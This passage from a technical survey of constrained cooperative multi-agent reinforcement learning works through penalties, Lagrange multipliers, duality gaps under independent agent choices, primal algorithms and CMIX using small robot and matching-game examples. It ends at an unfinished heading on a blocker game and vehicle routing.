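When the penalty per fast robot is exactly 6, all joint actions tie, because the team's reward minus the penalty is $10k + 4(10-k) - 6k = 40$ for any number $k$ of fast robots. Sending four robots down the fast route, the best allowed choice, therefore scores the same as sending all ten. A multiplier that adjusts during training, the subject of the next section, can reach 6 but can't by itself limit the fast route to four robots.

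Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a continuous example in which no penalty coefficient yields the correct solution. The problem is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. But if the coefficient $c$ is below 1, $\cos x + c \sin x$ is lowest at $\pi/2$, which violates the limit. If $c$ is above 1, it is lowest at 0, which is further below the limit than necessary. At $c = 1$ these two points are the only minimisers, so the penalty still doesn't give the correct solution.

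Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off, so the designer learns the resulting level of the constraint only after training. In one of their examples, finding a coefficient that removes half of a neural network's weights takes seven training runs, while a constrained method needs one. Yang and colleagues tested DeCOM against a fixed-penalty baseline, using non-zero penalty weights from 0.1 to 100. A designer can also relax a requirement by lowering the coefficient, and the change looks like ordinary tuning. Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties only for non-negotiable requirements and accept them for preferences.

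Random choice can meet the limit if the limit applies only on average. If each robot independently takes the fast route with probability 0.4, the expected number of fast robots is 4 and the expected reward is 64. But the number varies because the robots can't adjust to each other's choices, and it exceeds 4 about 37% of the time. To bring that below 1%, the robots would have to lower the probability to about 0.15, which reduces the expected reward to 49.

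If the fast route gets crowded, the right price can make it optimal to send the correct number of robots. Suppose the first robot to switch from slow to fast adds 10 to the team reward, the second adds 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. At a price of 6.5, the team should send four, because the fourth adds 7 and the fifth only 6. Without the price, the team value was monotonic, since going fast always added something. With the price, a robot should go fast only if fewer than four others do, so the team value is no longer monotonic. Identical robots with identical utilities also still all choose the same route.

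### Separate values for reward and cost

An alternative is to learn the reward and the cost separately and combine them when the agents choose. Let $Q^r_i$ and $Q^c_i$ be agent $i$'s utilities for reward and cost. If both team values are sums, then for any fixed price

$$Q^r_{tot} - \lambda Q^c_{tot} = \sum_i \big( Q^r_i(h_i, a_i) - \lambda Q^c_i(h_i, a_i) \big)$$

Each agent can maximise its own term, and the result is exactly the joint action with the highest combined value. With two non-linear monotonic mixers, the same local rule can select the worst joint action. Suppose two robots have these team values:

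| Robots going fast | Reward value | Cost value | Reward − 1.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Each robot gets a reward utility of 1 and a cost utility of 1 for going fast, and 0 for both if it goes slow. One mixer turns the sum of the reward utilities into 0, 4 or 10, and the other turns the sum of the cost utilities into 0, 1 or 4. Both mixers are monotonic and fit the table exactly. With a weight of 1.5 on cost, each robot scores going fast at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and going slow at 0. Both therefore go slow, for a combined value of 0, even though both going fast would give 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4.

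The local rule fails here because a utility has no fixed unit. Training could have produced a reward utility of 5 for going fast, with a mixer that first divides by 5. The team values would be identical, but each robot would score going fast at 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and both would go fast. When the team value is a sum of utilities, one unit of any utility adds one unit to the team value, so the subtraction is meaningful.

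Rescaling doesn't fix every case. With a penalty weight of 3, the combined values for zero, one and two fast robots are 0, 1 and −2, so exactly one robot should go fast. Robots with identical utilities can't split up this way, whatever the scale. Robots with different utilities can, for example if the reward utility for going fast is 4 for robot 1 and 2 for robot 2. But neither mixer's training loss favours those numbers. Constrained versions of QMIX, including CMIX, have to deal with this mismatch.

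*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) avoids the problem by using sums over pairs of agents. Its method, CG-CMARL, learns a reward value and a cost value for each pair, combines them using a given weight on the cost, and adds up the results. The combination is exact for the learned values. As in PairVDN, a pair's term can represent a collision between its two members, but the agents can no longer choose their actions separately and must exchange messages to find a good joint action.

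Even with sums, the reward and cost values have to describe the same future behaviour. CG-CMARL's cost value predicts what happens if the agents take the current action and then ignore the constraint, choosing the actions with the highest reward values. But the agents actually weigh the constraint at every later step, so the prediction overstates future violations. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that this errs on the side of caution. They also describe a version that takes the constraint's weight as an input and learns a separate policy for each weight, which removes the mismatch but requires more training data.

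### When separate choices are enough

Separate choices still work if the constraint restricts each agent on its own. Formally, the allowed joint actions must form a *product set*,

$$\mathcal{C} = C_1 \times C_2 \times \dots \times C_N$$

where $C_i$ is a set of actions for agent $i$, and any combination of actions from these sets is allowed. If the team value is also monotonic, as in VDN and QMIX, each agent can simply choose the action in $C_i$ with the highest utility.

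The proof is the switching argument for QMIX, with each agent limited to its own set. We start from any allowed joint action and switch the agents, one at a time, to their best actions within $C_i$. Each switch gives another allowed joint action, because any combination of actions from the agents' sets is allowed, and monotonicity ensures that no switch lowers the team value. The final joint action is therefore allowed and has at least as high a team value as the starting one.

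Even for a product set, IGM alone does not guarantee that the agents' separate choices give the best allowed joint action. The utilities of the two robots at the crossing in the first section satisfied IGM. If robot 2 has to go because its brakes have failed, robot 1 still prefers going to waiting, so the team receives −10 instead of 5. IGM guarantees only that separate choices give the best joint action overall, so it guarantees nothing once a constraint removes that action. Methods that enforce IGM without monotonicity, such as QTRAN and QPLEX, therefore lose their guarantee in cases where VDN and QMIX keep theirs.

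No similar guarantee is possible for a set that is not a product. Such a set excludes some joint action $\mathbf{b}$ even though each agent's part of $\mathbf{b}$ appears in some allowed joint action. If every agent has utility 1 for its part of $\mathbf{b}$ and 0 for its other actions, agents that choose separately will select $\mathbf{b}$. Preventing this for all possible utilities requires forbidding at least one agent its part of $\mathbf{b}$, which also rules out every allowed joint action that includes that part.

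A speed limit for each robot gives a product set. So does a list of areas that each robot must avoid, provided each robot can tell from its own history which actions would take it there. The rule about the doors does not give a product set, because it allows each robot to choose left or right but forbids two of the four combinations.

The same condition applies to shields when each agent has to filter its own actions. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites earlier work that uses a logic solver to check whether there are local action sets whose product contains only safe joint actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one such method excludes safe joint actions that depend on coordination.

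### Dividing the limit in advance

If the allowed set is not a product, the designer can pick a product set inside it. In *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of planning methods, de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021) call this *preallocation* when the limit concerns a shared resource. Each agent receives a share beforehand and can use it without coordinating with the others. The agent must stay within its share whatever happens if the limit is hard, but only on average if the limit applies in expectation.

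Suppose three robots can each charge at 0, 3 or 6 kW, and the circuit can carry 12 kW. Of the 27 joint actions, 23 stay within the limit. If each robot must choose independently from a fixed set of rates, and every combination must stay within the limit, at most 12 joint actions are available. This largest product set allows one robot up to 6 kW and the other two up to 3 kW each, so those two can never charge at 6 kW, even when the other robots are not charging. De Nijs and colleagues point out that preallocation divides the resource before anyone knows who will need it. Dividing it while the agents are working requires communication.

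Equal shares can be especially wasteful. In the budget example, a limit of 4 split equally among ten robots gives each a share of 0.4. A fast trip uses 1 unit of the budget, so under a hard limit no robot can go fast, and the team earns 40 instead of 64. Giving four of the robots a share of 1 each avoids this loss, but the designer has to decide which four.

Aydeniz and colleagues trained teams of rovers to explore an area without colliding too often. One version had a single limit for the whole team, and the other gave each rover an equal share of it. The version with the team limit performed better as the number of rovers grew, up to ten in the tests. But it also used a cost estimate based on all the rovers' information, while the other used local estimates, so the division of the limit may not explain the whole difference. In three smaller games with three cooperating agents, the team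 limit led to faster learning in one and made no significant difference in the other two.

### Costs that belong to no single agent

Kushwaha and colleagues suggest splitting a team cost into individual costs when unsafe events are local to each agent, but warn that many constraints, including collision avoidance, cannot be split this way. An agent that sees only its own surroundings may also be unable to tell whether the team is complying with a constraint. They regard designing local costs that provably keep the whole team safe as an unsolved problem.

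The budget example shows that the difficulty arises even when the cost splits across robots. Each robot's energy use depends only on its own choices, and the total is the sum. But a hard limit on that total doesn't give a product set, because whether a robot can make another fast trip depends on how many the others are making.

One reply is that many of these failures are ties that agents with distinct roles can break. In the door game, a rule that robot 1 takes the left door and robot 2 the right removes the problem. Fu and colleagues found that agents can learn such roles. In their game with payoffs of 1 and 0, two agents that share one random policy can earn at most 0.5 on average, while agents with separate policies can learn to earn 1. In Bridge, a shared policy averaged −0.64, and adding identifiers or using separate networks raised this to −0.48, the best possible reward. These agents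 learned policies directly, so the result does not show that identifiers would also fix the problem in QMIX. Separate networks can also be hard to train. On MMM2, the StarCraft map with ten agents, agents with separate networks won 13% of battles, while agents that shared a network with identifiers won 91%.

Fixed roles reduce flexibility, and the loss grows with the size of the team. With four robots and four doors, 24 of the 256 joint actions send every robot through a different door. A product set made up only of these actions can contain just one of them, because no two robots can have a door in common, which leaves each robot with a single door. If a door is blocked for the robot assigned to it, that robot can't swap doors with a teammate without telling the teammate.

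The other approach is to let agents communicate their choices. Fu and colleagues trained agents that act in sequence, each seeing the actions earlier agents have chosen. In the four-agent version of their game, they learned to use all 24 successful joint actions, while agents choosing independently settled on just one. The method learns more slowly, particularly with many agents, and needs a reliable communication channel at every step.

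Robots that choose in sequence can stay safe but still miss their best allowed joint action. Suppose robot 1's utilities are 3 for the left door and 2 for the right, robot 2's are 5 for the left and 1 for the right, and the team value is their sum. If robot 1 chooses first and goes left, robot 2 has to go right, for a total of 4. Swapping doors would give 7, but robot 1 would need robot 2's utilities as well as the rule to make that choice.

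## Pricing violations with a Lagrange multiplier, and the duality gap

A designer who uses a fixed penalty has to guess its size. A *Lagrange multiplier* is a penalty per unit of cost that the training algorithm adjusts, raising it while the team's cost exceeds the limit and lowering it while the cost stays within the limit. Theory supports this method well for a single agent, but part of that support fails when several agents choose independently.

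### Adjusting the price during training

For a limit $V_c(\pi) \le d$ on the expected discounted cost, the *Lagrangian* is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

While the price $\lambda$ is fixed, $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the policy that maximises the Lagrangian is the one with the highest return for the priced reward $r - \lambda c$. The *primal-dual* method alternates between the policy and the price:

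1. Train the team on the reward $r - \lambda c$, as if there were no limit.
2. Run the trained policy and estimate its expected cost $V_c$.
3. Set the new price to $\max\{0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(V_c - d)\}$, where $\beta$ is a step size.
4. Return to step 1 with the new price.

Suppose the warehouse robots may use up to 40 kWh per shift and currently use 46. With $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier rises by 0.3. If they later use 38 kWh, it falls by 0.1. A team with several limits has a separate multiplier for each.

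Any cooperative learner can carry out step 1, including VDN and QMIX. The replay buffer has to store rewards and costs separately, because the multiplier may have changed since the team played an episode. Most algorithms update the multiplier before training has finished, but slowly enough for the policy to keep up. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) analyses a version in which value estimates change fastest, policies more slowly and multipliers slowest of all. CG-CMARL, by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, also uses a multiplier to penalise violations, and MAPPO-Lagrangian adds one to MAPPO.

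Adjusting the multiplier does not remove the problems described in the previous section. The penalized reward can still be non-monotonic. The theory also assumes that step 1 finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of the multiplier, which neither VDN nor QMIX guarantees.

### Why prices work for one agent

Take the robot from the first section, with its fast route (reward 10, energy 2), its slow route (reward 4, no energy) and its average limit of 1 unit. At price $\lambda$, the highest value of the Lagrangian is

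$$g(\lambda) = \max(10 - 2\lambda,\; 4) + \lambda$$

The value $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the reward of any allowed policy for every multiplier $\lambda$, because a policy within the limit has a Lagrangian at least as high as its reward. The lowest of these bounds is the *dual value*. Here the dual value is 7, at $\lambda = 3$, and the robot earns exactly 7 by tossing a fair coin between the routes. The *duality gap* is the difference between the dual value and the best reward within the limits, and *strong duality* holds when this gap is zero.

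*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved strong duality for a single agent with a general class of policies, and extended the analysis to flexible neural networks. Strong duality holds because finding the best policy can be written as a linear programme over $\nu(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Kushwaha and colleagues write out this programme. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these shares, and the achievable shares form a convex set because for any two policies there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs. The argument assumes a single fixed model of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a single-agent example in which model uncertainty creates a duality gap, which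 disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

Even when the duality gap is zero, the last policy may not be the right one. At a price of 3 the two routes tie, and a robot that always takes the fast one uses twice its limit. Khan and Subramanian (2023) also point out in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* that a policy that maximises the priced reward may violate the constraints even at the best price. During training, the price moves back and forth across 3, and the robot switches routes each time. One remedy is to store the policies from all iterations and draw one at random before each trip, which approximates the coin toss.

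### What changes when agents choose independently

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that strong duality can fail for a team. Every agent in their model sees the full state, so hidden information is not the cause. The cause is that the agents have a *product policy*, which means that they choose independently of one another, given the state. For two agents, the shares of time then have to satisfy

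$$\nu(s, a_1, a_2)\;\nu(s) = \nu_1(s, a_1)\;\nu_2(s, a_2)$$

where $\nu(s)$ is the share of time the team spends in state $s$, and $\nu_i(s,a_i)$ is the share in which agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ there. In words, the probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

The shares that satisfy this equation do not form a convex set. Two robots that always go left have a product policy, and so do two that always go right. But no product policy achieves the average, in which the robots go left together half the time and right together the other half. If each robot tosses its own coin, they go different ways half the time. Chen and colleagues point out that optimisation problems with such constraints have no known polynomial-time algorithm, although one exists for a single agent with limits and for a team without limits.

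The dual value is the same whether or not the agents have to choose independently. At any fixed price, the priced task has no limits, so some deterministic joint policy is optimal, and every deterministic joint policy is a product policy. The dual value equals the best reward that a team able to coordinate its random choices can earn within the limits, and the duality gap is the reward lost when the agents must choose independently. Chen and colleagues showed that the gap is positive exactly when no optimal joint policy within the limits is a product policy.

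### A matching game with a gap

The example has one state, two agents and a discount factor of 1/2. At every step, each agent chooses A or B. The game has two safety scores that must meet a minimum, instead of costs with an upper limit.

| | Reward | Safety score 1 | Safety score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both choose B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 |

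The expected discounted total of each safety score must be at least 1/8. A payoff of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If the agents choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the problem is therefore

$$\max_{p,q}\; 2pq + 2(1-p)(1-q) \quad \text{such that} \quad 2pq \ge \tfrac18, \quad 2(1-p)(1-q) \ge \tfrac18$$

The agents should match as often as possible, but they have to match sometimes on A and sometimes on B. If they choose independently, the best they can do is each choose A with probability 1/4 (or each with probability 3/4). The safety totals are then 1/8 and 9/8, and the reward is 5/4.

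With prices $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on falling short, matching on A is worth $1 + \lambda_1$ per step and matching on B is worth $1 + \lambda_2$. The best response is always to match on the action with the higher price, so

$$g(\lambda) = 2 + 2\max(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) - \tfrac18(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$$

The second term outweighs the third unless both multipliers are zero, so the dual value is 2 and the duality gap is 2 − 5/4 = 3/4.

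The game has a duality gap even though it satisfies *Slater's condition*, a standard requirement for strong duality in convex problems. The condition requires only that some policy meet every limit with room to spare. One such policy is for each agent to toss a fair coin, which makes both safety totals 1/2, four times the minimum.

With a step size of 0.1, the primal-dual method proceeds as follows:

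| Iteration | Price 1 | Price 2 | The agents choose | Safety total 1 | Safety total 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | both A | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0125 | both B | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0 | both A | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows then repeat forever, so the team always earns 2 and always violates one of the limits. Better learning in step 1 wouldn't help, because on uniformly random data VDN already finds the best response whenever the prices differ. It ranks A first when price 1 is higher and B first when price 2 is higher.

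No joint action meets both limits if the agents repeat it at every step, which is a problem for VDN and QMIX because their agents act greedily. The agents can meet both limits by sharing a coin flip that decides whether they both choose A or both choose B. They then earn 2, each safety total is 1, and the duality gap closes.

The agents could also choose by time step instead of by coin flip. If both choose A at the first step and B at every later step, the first step contributes 1 and the later ones contribute 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, so the reward and safety totals are the same as with the coin. This policy is deterministic, but Chen and colleagues' analysis excludes it because the agents' choices depend on more than the state. VDN and QMIX agents have memory and could represent it, but a fixed multiplier gives them no incentive to learn it. If one action has a higher value under that multiplier,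 always matching on that action is better, and if the values are equal, every way of matching is equally good.

Memory can't help if the game lasts only one step. With the thresholds halved to 1/16, agents that choose independently earn at most 5/8 in the one-step game, while agents that share a coin flip earn 1.

This version contradicts a theorem by Khan and Subramanian, who claim strong duality for agents that choose actions independently based on their own histories. Their proof needs a value function that is convex over a convex set of policies. Averaging two joint policies generally does not give a product policy. Averaging each agent's policy separately does, but the value is not convex under that averaging.

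Researchers also disagree about strong duality in constrained *potential games*. In a potential game, a single function tracks how each agent's return changes when only that agent changes its policy. A team with one shared reward is a special case. Feng, Dorothy and Fu rely on Slater's condition for strong duality in potential games with a shared constraint. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues find that constrained potential games do not satisfy strong duality, and call Lagrangian methods "potentially unsafe" there. When agents choose independently, Slater's condition does not guarantee strong duality even with one constraint. Suppose a team plays a single step, earns 1 if both agents choose A, and must have both choose B at least half the time. Slater's condition holds because always choosing B more than satisfies the constraint. Agents that coordinate with a shared coin flip earn 0.5 on average,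 but independent agents earn at most about 0.09.

### How far the trained policies can miss their limits

Chen and colleagues also analysed how the gap $\Delta$ affects the primal-dual method. Suppose the algorithm runs for $T$ iterations and then picks one of its $T$ policies at random. They show that the expected reward falls below that of the best product policy by at most an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their bound on the violations, each weighted by a cap on its Lagrange multiplier, has a similar error plus a term of $2\Delta$ that does not shrink with more training.

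This second bound does not hold for individual policies. The proof compares the algorithm's multipliers with reference multipliers that must stay fixed, but it changes the reference multipliers at every iteration. In the matching game, every policy violates one limit by 1/8. The weights are at least 14.7, so the weighted violation is at least 1.83, while $2\Delta$ is 1.5. The robot choosing between two routes is a simpler counterexample. Its duality gap is zero, but half of its policies exceed the energy limit by a full unit, however long training lasts.

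The bound does hold, without the $2\Delta$ term, for safety values averaged over all iterations. Drawing one iteration at random for the whole team gives the agents shared randomness, so the single-agent theory applies. In the matching game, the average safety total is 1 for each score. The agents have to use the same draw, because if each drew its own iteration, they would match only half the time and earn 1, less than the 5/4 that the best product policy earns.

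*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) also proves a guarantee about the average excess cost. After each episode, the multiplier changes by the step size times the excess cost, except that it can't fall below zero. The total excess cost therefore can't be larger than the multiplier's total rise divided by the step size. If the multiplier grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average excess approaches zero or falls below it. This limits the average cost during training, but the final policy is guaranteed to comply only if the policy and the multiplier have both stopped changing, which never happens in the matching game.

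Kahe and Kebriaei accept that there may be a duality gap and look for conditions under which the final policy still satisfies the constraints. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the Lagrange multipliers and averages it with its neighbours' estimates. They prove that all the constraints hold if the multipliers converge to values strictly inside their permitted range. But their convergence proof assumes that each set of multipliers leads to a unique policy, which changes continuously as the multipliers change. In the matching game, a tiny change in the multipliers switches the best response from A to B, and the multipliers that give the lowest bound are zero, at the edge of the range.

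### Changing the policy without prices

Chen and colleagues proposed a *primal* algorithm, which uses no multipliers. At each iteration it estimates the safety values in random order. If it finds one that is too low by more than a set tolerance, it updates the policies to raise that value; otherwise it updates them to raise the reward. To update its policy, each agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by $e^{\alpha Q_i}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $Q_i$ is the action's expected return, averaged over what the teammates currently do. The team has a product policy throughout, so the analysis doesn't involve the duality gap.

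A different error takes its place. The *advantage* $A(s,\mathbf{a})$ of a joint action is the amount by which its expected return exceeds that of the current policy. An agent's local advantage $A_i(s,a_i)$ is the same quantity for its own action, averaged over its teammates' choices. The *advantage gap* is the largest possible mismatch between the two, over all states, joint actions and policies:

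$$\zeta = \sup_{s,\,\mathbf{a},\,\pi}\;\Big|\,A(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_i A_i(s,a_i)\,\Big|$$

The algorithm's error bounds have one part that shrinks as training continues and another proportional to $\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$ that does not.

Chen and colleagues proved that $\zeta$ is zero exactly when, for every policy, the true team value is a sum of one term per agent, $\sum_i \tilde{Q}_i(s,a_i)$. This is VDN's form, with the state in place of the agents' histories. If the reward and every safety score have exactly this form, the lasting error disappears, but a score for collisions generally doesn't have it. Chen and colleagues call the form commonly used and cite the 2020 QMIX paper, but a monotonic mixture need not be a sum, so tasks that suit QMIX can still have an advantage gap. Training VDN on a task whose true values don't have this form doesn't remove the gap, because $\zeta$ depends on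 the true values and not on the network that approximates them.

The error bound can also be uninformative. In the matching game, $\zeta$ is 2 for the reward, so $\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 8, although no policy earns more than 2. Chen and colleagues nevertheless proved that, from a range of starting policies around the solution at 1/4, the algorithm gets close to that solution and stays within both limits. In simulations from five such starts, with a step size of 0.001, it met the limits after about 2,500 iterations. But if both agents start by choosing A and B equally often, neither action is better on average, so with exact estimates the team stays at a reward of 1.

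A second game reverses the ranking of the two methods. The team earns 1 only if both agents choose A. The single safety score is 1 whenever their actions match, and its total must be at least 1.8. Always choosing A earns 2 and has a safety total of 2, so the policy that maximises reward also meets the limit. The primal-dual method finds this policy in the first iteration. The primal algorithm fails if the agents' probabilities of choosing A initially add up to 1, for example 0.9 and 0.1, because its updates keep the sum at 1 and so the safety total never rises above 1.

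This failure occurs only when the start is exactly balanced, but a slight imbalance can be nearly as bad. If the sum starts just below 1, the agents drift towards both choosing B. They then meet the limit but earn less than 0.01, and they stay there because they would mismatch too often on the way back to A.

### When to expect a gap

Chen and colleagues proved that the gap can be positive, but they did not establish how large it is in realistic tasks. Their general upper bound is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the highest return possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also tested one larger problem, in which two agents cross a 4 × 4 grid from a shared starting cell to a shared target, with a limit on collisions.

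At first the limit allowed no collisions beyond the unavoidable one at the start. The best policy, which sends the agents along two separate paths, is deterministic, so there is no duality gap. The primal-dual method reached the best reward within 3 iterations and the primal algorithm within 70. Chen and colleagues then relaxed the limit on the discounted collision total from 1 to 1.1, which made the gap positive, though they did not report its size. Both methods still reached a near-optimal reward, but their safety values became less stable and occasionally broke the limit. The stricter limit was easier to handle in this task because the agents could satisfy it with fixed roles.

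Average budgets can be easier still. The ten robots in the previous section, with a fast route (reward 10, cost 1), a slow route (reward 4, no cost) and a total limit of 4, can earn 64 by choosing independently at random if the limit applies only on average. The upper bound at price $\lambda$ is

$$g(\lambda) = 10\max(10-\lambda,\; 4) + 4\lambda$$

The dual function's lowest value is also 64, at a multiplier of 6, so the duality gap is zero. The reward and the cost are both sums over robots that don't affect one another, so coordinating their random choices would not change either average.

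*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) studies teams with separable dynamics, where the agents' actions don't affect one another's transitions. Each policy takes the current Lagrange multiplier as an extra input, which is called state augmentation, so the agents can change their behaviour as the multiplier changes. The agents agree on the multiplier by exchanging estimates. The paper proves that the constraint violation approaches zero with more rounds of exchange, smaller multiplier steps, a better-connected network or more expressive policies. Its experiments use a fixed step size, so the multiplier stays near its optimal value without converging to it.

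If the agents cannot communicate after deployment, the designer can give them all the same random number before each run, which they can use to select the same stored policy. Each agent then acts greedily on its own observations for the rest of the run, as VDN and QMIX require. The limit holds only on average over many runs, and in the matching game every run would still violate one of the two minimums.

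## CMIX and other constrained versions of QMIX

CMIX extends QMIX to tasks with both average and peak constraints, without using a Lagrange multiplier. Liu and colleagues treat the reward as another quantity that must reach a minimum, and train the agents to improve whichever requirement is closest to failing.

### Turning the reward into a constraint

CMIX expresses every limit as a *margin*, a quantity that must not fall below zero. For an energy budget of 40 kWh, the margin is 40 kWh minus the expected use. CMIX then rewrites the problem in three steps.

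First, the team's expected return has to reach a lower bound $\delta$, which gives the reward a margin too:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t - (1-\gamma)\,\delta\big)\Big] \ge 0$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ spreads $\delta$ over the time steps. If $\delta$ equals the highest return achievable within the limits, any policy that satisfies all the constraints is optimal. That value is not known in advance, so at every step CMIX moves $\delta$ part of the way towards $r_t/(1-\gamma)$, the return from receiving the current reward forever.

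Second, for each violated peak constraint, CMIX subtracts a large constant $C$ from both the reward and the quantity behind every average constraint. An exact conversion would need an infinite penalty. With a finite one, a team that would otherwise meet the average constraints with room to spare can violate some peak constraints and still meet the average ones. If every margin would otherwise be 5 and $C$ is 100, one violation in every twenty runs reduces the margins to zero (ignoring discounting), which still satisfies the average constraints.

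Third, the policy maximises the smallest margin. If $Q^o_{tot}$ is the team margin for constraint $o$, with $o = 0$ for the reward, the team solves

$$\max_\pi \min_o \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q^o_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a})\big]$$

If any policy satisfies all the constraints, the policy with the largest minimum margin does too. This holds even when agents choose independently and strong duality fails.

The earlier robot illustrates these steps. It can take a fast route (reward 10, energy 2) or a slow route (reward 4, no energy), and its average energy use must not exceed 1 unit. If it takes the fast route with probability $p$, its reward margin is $4 + 6p - \delta$ and its energy margin is $1 - 2p$. With $\delta = 10$, the smaller margin is largest at $p = 7/8$, where both margins are −0.75 and the average reward is 9.25. Lowering $\delta$ to 9.25 reduces the best $p$ to about 0.78. Repeating this leads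 to $\delta = 7$ and $p = 1/2$, which is optimal here. A Lagrange multiplier would leave the robot switching between the two routes. Liu and colleagues do not prove that the adaptive bound settles at the right value in general.

### Why the agents solve a different problem from the team

Each CMIX agent learns a separate utility $Q^o_i$ for every constraint. CMIX-M gives each constraint its own monotonic mixer $f_o$, which combines the agents' utilities into the team margin. CMIX-S uses one mixer for all the constraints. The training loss is the sum of the usual squared errors for each constraint.

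To act, agent $i$ chooses probabilities for its actions that solve a local version of the problem:

$$\max_{\pi_i} \min_o \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[Q^o_i(h_i,a_i)\big]$$

It then draws an action at random from these probabilities, whereas VDN and QMIX agents always take the action with the highest utility. The margins cover only the future, so energy the team saved earlier in a shift does not count towards its budget.

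The local problem differs from the team's because each agent protects its own smallest margin. Consider agents that choose without randomising, and let $m_i = \min_o Q^o_i$ be agent $i$'s smallest utility. Define $g(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \min_o f_o(x_1,\dots,x_N)$, the lowest output of any mixer for the same inputs. This function is monotonic because every mixer is, so agents that each maximise $m_i$ also maximise $g(m_1,\dots,m_N)$. Liu and colleagues compare this with the team's real objective:

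$$\min_o f_o(Q^o_1,\dots,Q^o_N) \;\ge\; \min_o g(Q^o_1,\dots,Q^o_N) \;\ge\; g(m_1,\dots,m_N)$$

The first inequality holds because $g$ is never higher than any of the mixers. The second holds because replacing each utility with the agent's smallest one cannot raise $g$. The agents therefore maximise a lower bound on the team's smallest margin, so the joint action they choose may not maximise the smallest margin itself.

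Suppose two robots have a delivery target and an energy budget, and each team margin is the sum of the robots' contributions. If robot 1 works, it contributes 3 to the delivery margin and −1 to the energy margin. If robot 2 rests, it contributes −1 to the delivery margin and 3 to the energy margin. Each robot can also compromise by driving slowly, which contributes −0.5 to both margins. The table gives the team's delivery and energy margins.

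| | Robot 2 rests (−1, 3) | Robot 2 compromises (−0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 works (3, −1)** | (2, 2) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| **Robot 1 compromises (−0.5, −0.5)** | (−1.5, 2.5) | (−1, −1) |

When robot 1 works and robot 2 rests, the team meets both constraints with a margin of 2. But each robot's smallest margin is −1 for its part in this plan and −0.5 for compromising, so both compromise and the team violates both constraints.

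CMIX-M also has the mismatch of units described earlier for separate reward and cost mixers. If one mixer multiplies its inputs by 10 and another leaves them unchanged, utilities of 0.2 and 1 represent margins of 2 and 1, so the agent protects the larger margin instead of the smaller one. Sharing a mixer largely avoids this.

A similar error can arise when designers want a team to cope with the worst of several possible environments. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) shows that the environment that is worst for one agent may not be worst for the team. It therefore defines every agent's utility under the environment that is worst for the team.

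### What the gap loss can correct

Liu and colleagues add a second term to the training loss, the *gap loss*, which penalises the difference between the two ends of the inequality:

$$L_{gap} = \Big(\min_o f_o(Q^o_1,\dots,Q^o_N) - g(m_1,\dots,m_N)\Big)^2$$

A coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this loss. In the example, the team's smallest margin is 2 when robot 1 works and robot 2 rests, but the robots' individual smallest margins add up to −2. The gap is 4 and the loss is 16.

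Training can close this gap without changing any team margin, because the same sum can be divided between the robots in many ways. For example, it can subtract 2 from robot 1's delivery utilities and add 2 to robot 2's, then do the reverse for energy. Robot 1 then has utilities of (1, 1) for working and (−2.5, 1.5) for compromising, while robot 2 has (1, 1) for resting and (1.5, −2.5) for compromising. Both robots now choose their part of the best plan.

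However, the same change creates a gap of 4 for the joint action in which both robots compromise. If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, the total squared gap is 16 both before and after the change, and reaches its minimum of 8 halfway between. There, each robot does best by tossing a fair coin between its two actions. The team then satisfies both constraints on average, but with expected margins of only 0.5 each, when it could have had 2. The gap loss favours the full change only if the best plan is common enough in the data.

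The effect of the gap loss also varied in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In a small grid game, a large enough $\beta$ made training more stable and improved the results, particularly for CMIX-M. In a larger routing task, the gap loss helped CMIX-S, but CMIX-M did worse as $\beta$ increased. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra loss makes CMIX-M, which has more parameters, harder to train.

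### The blocker game and vehicle routing

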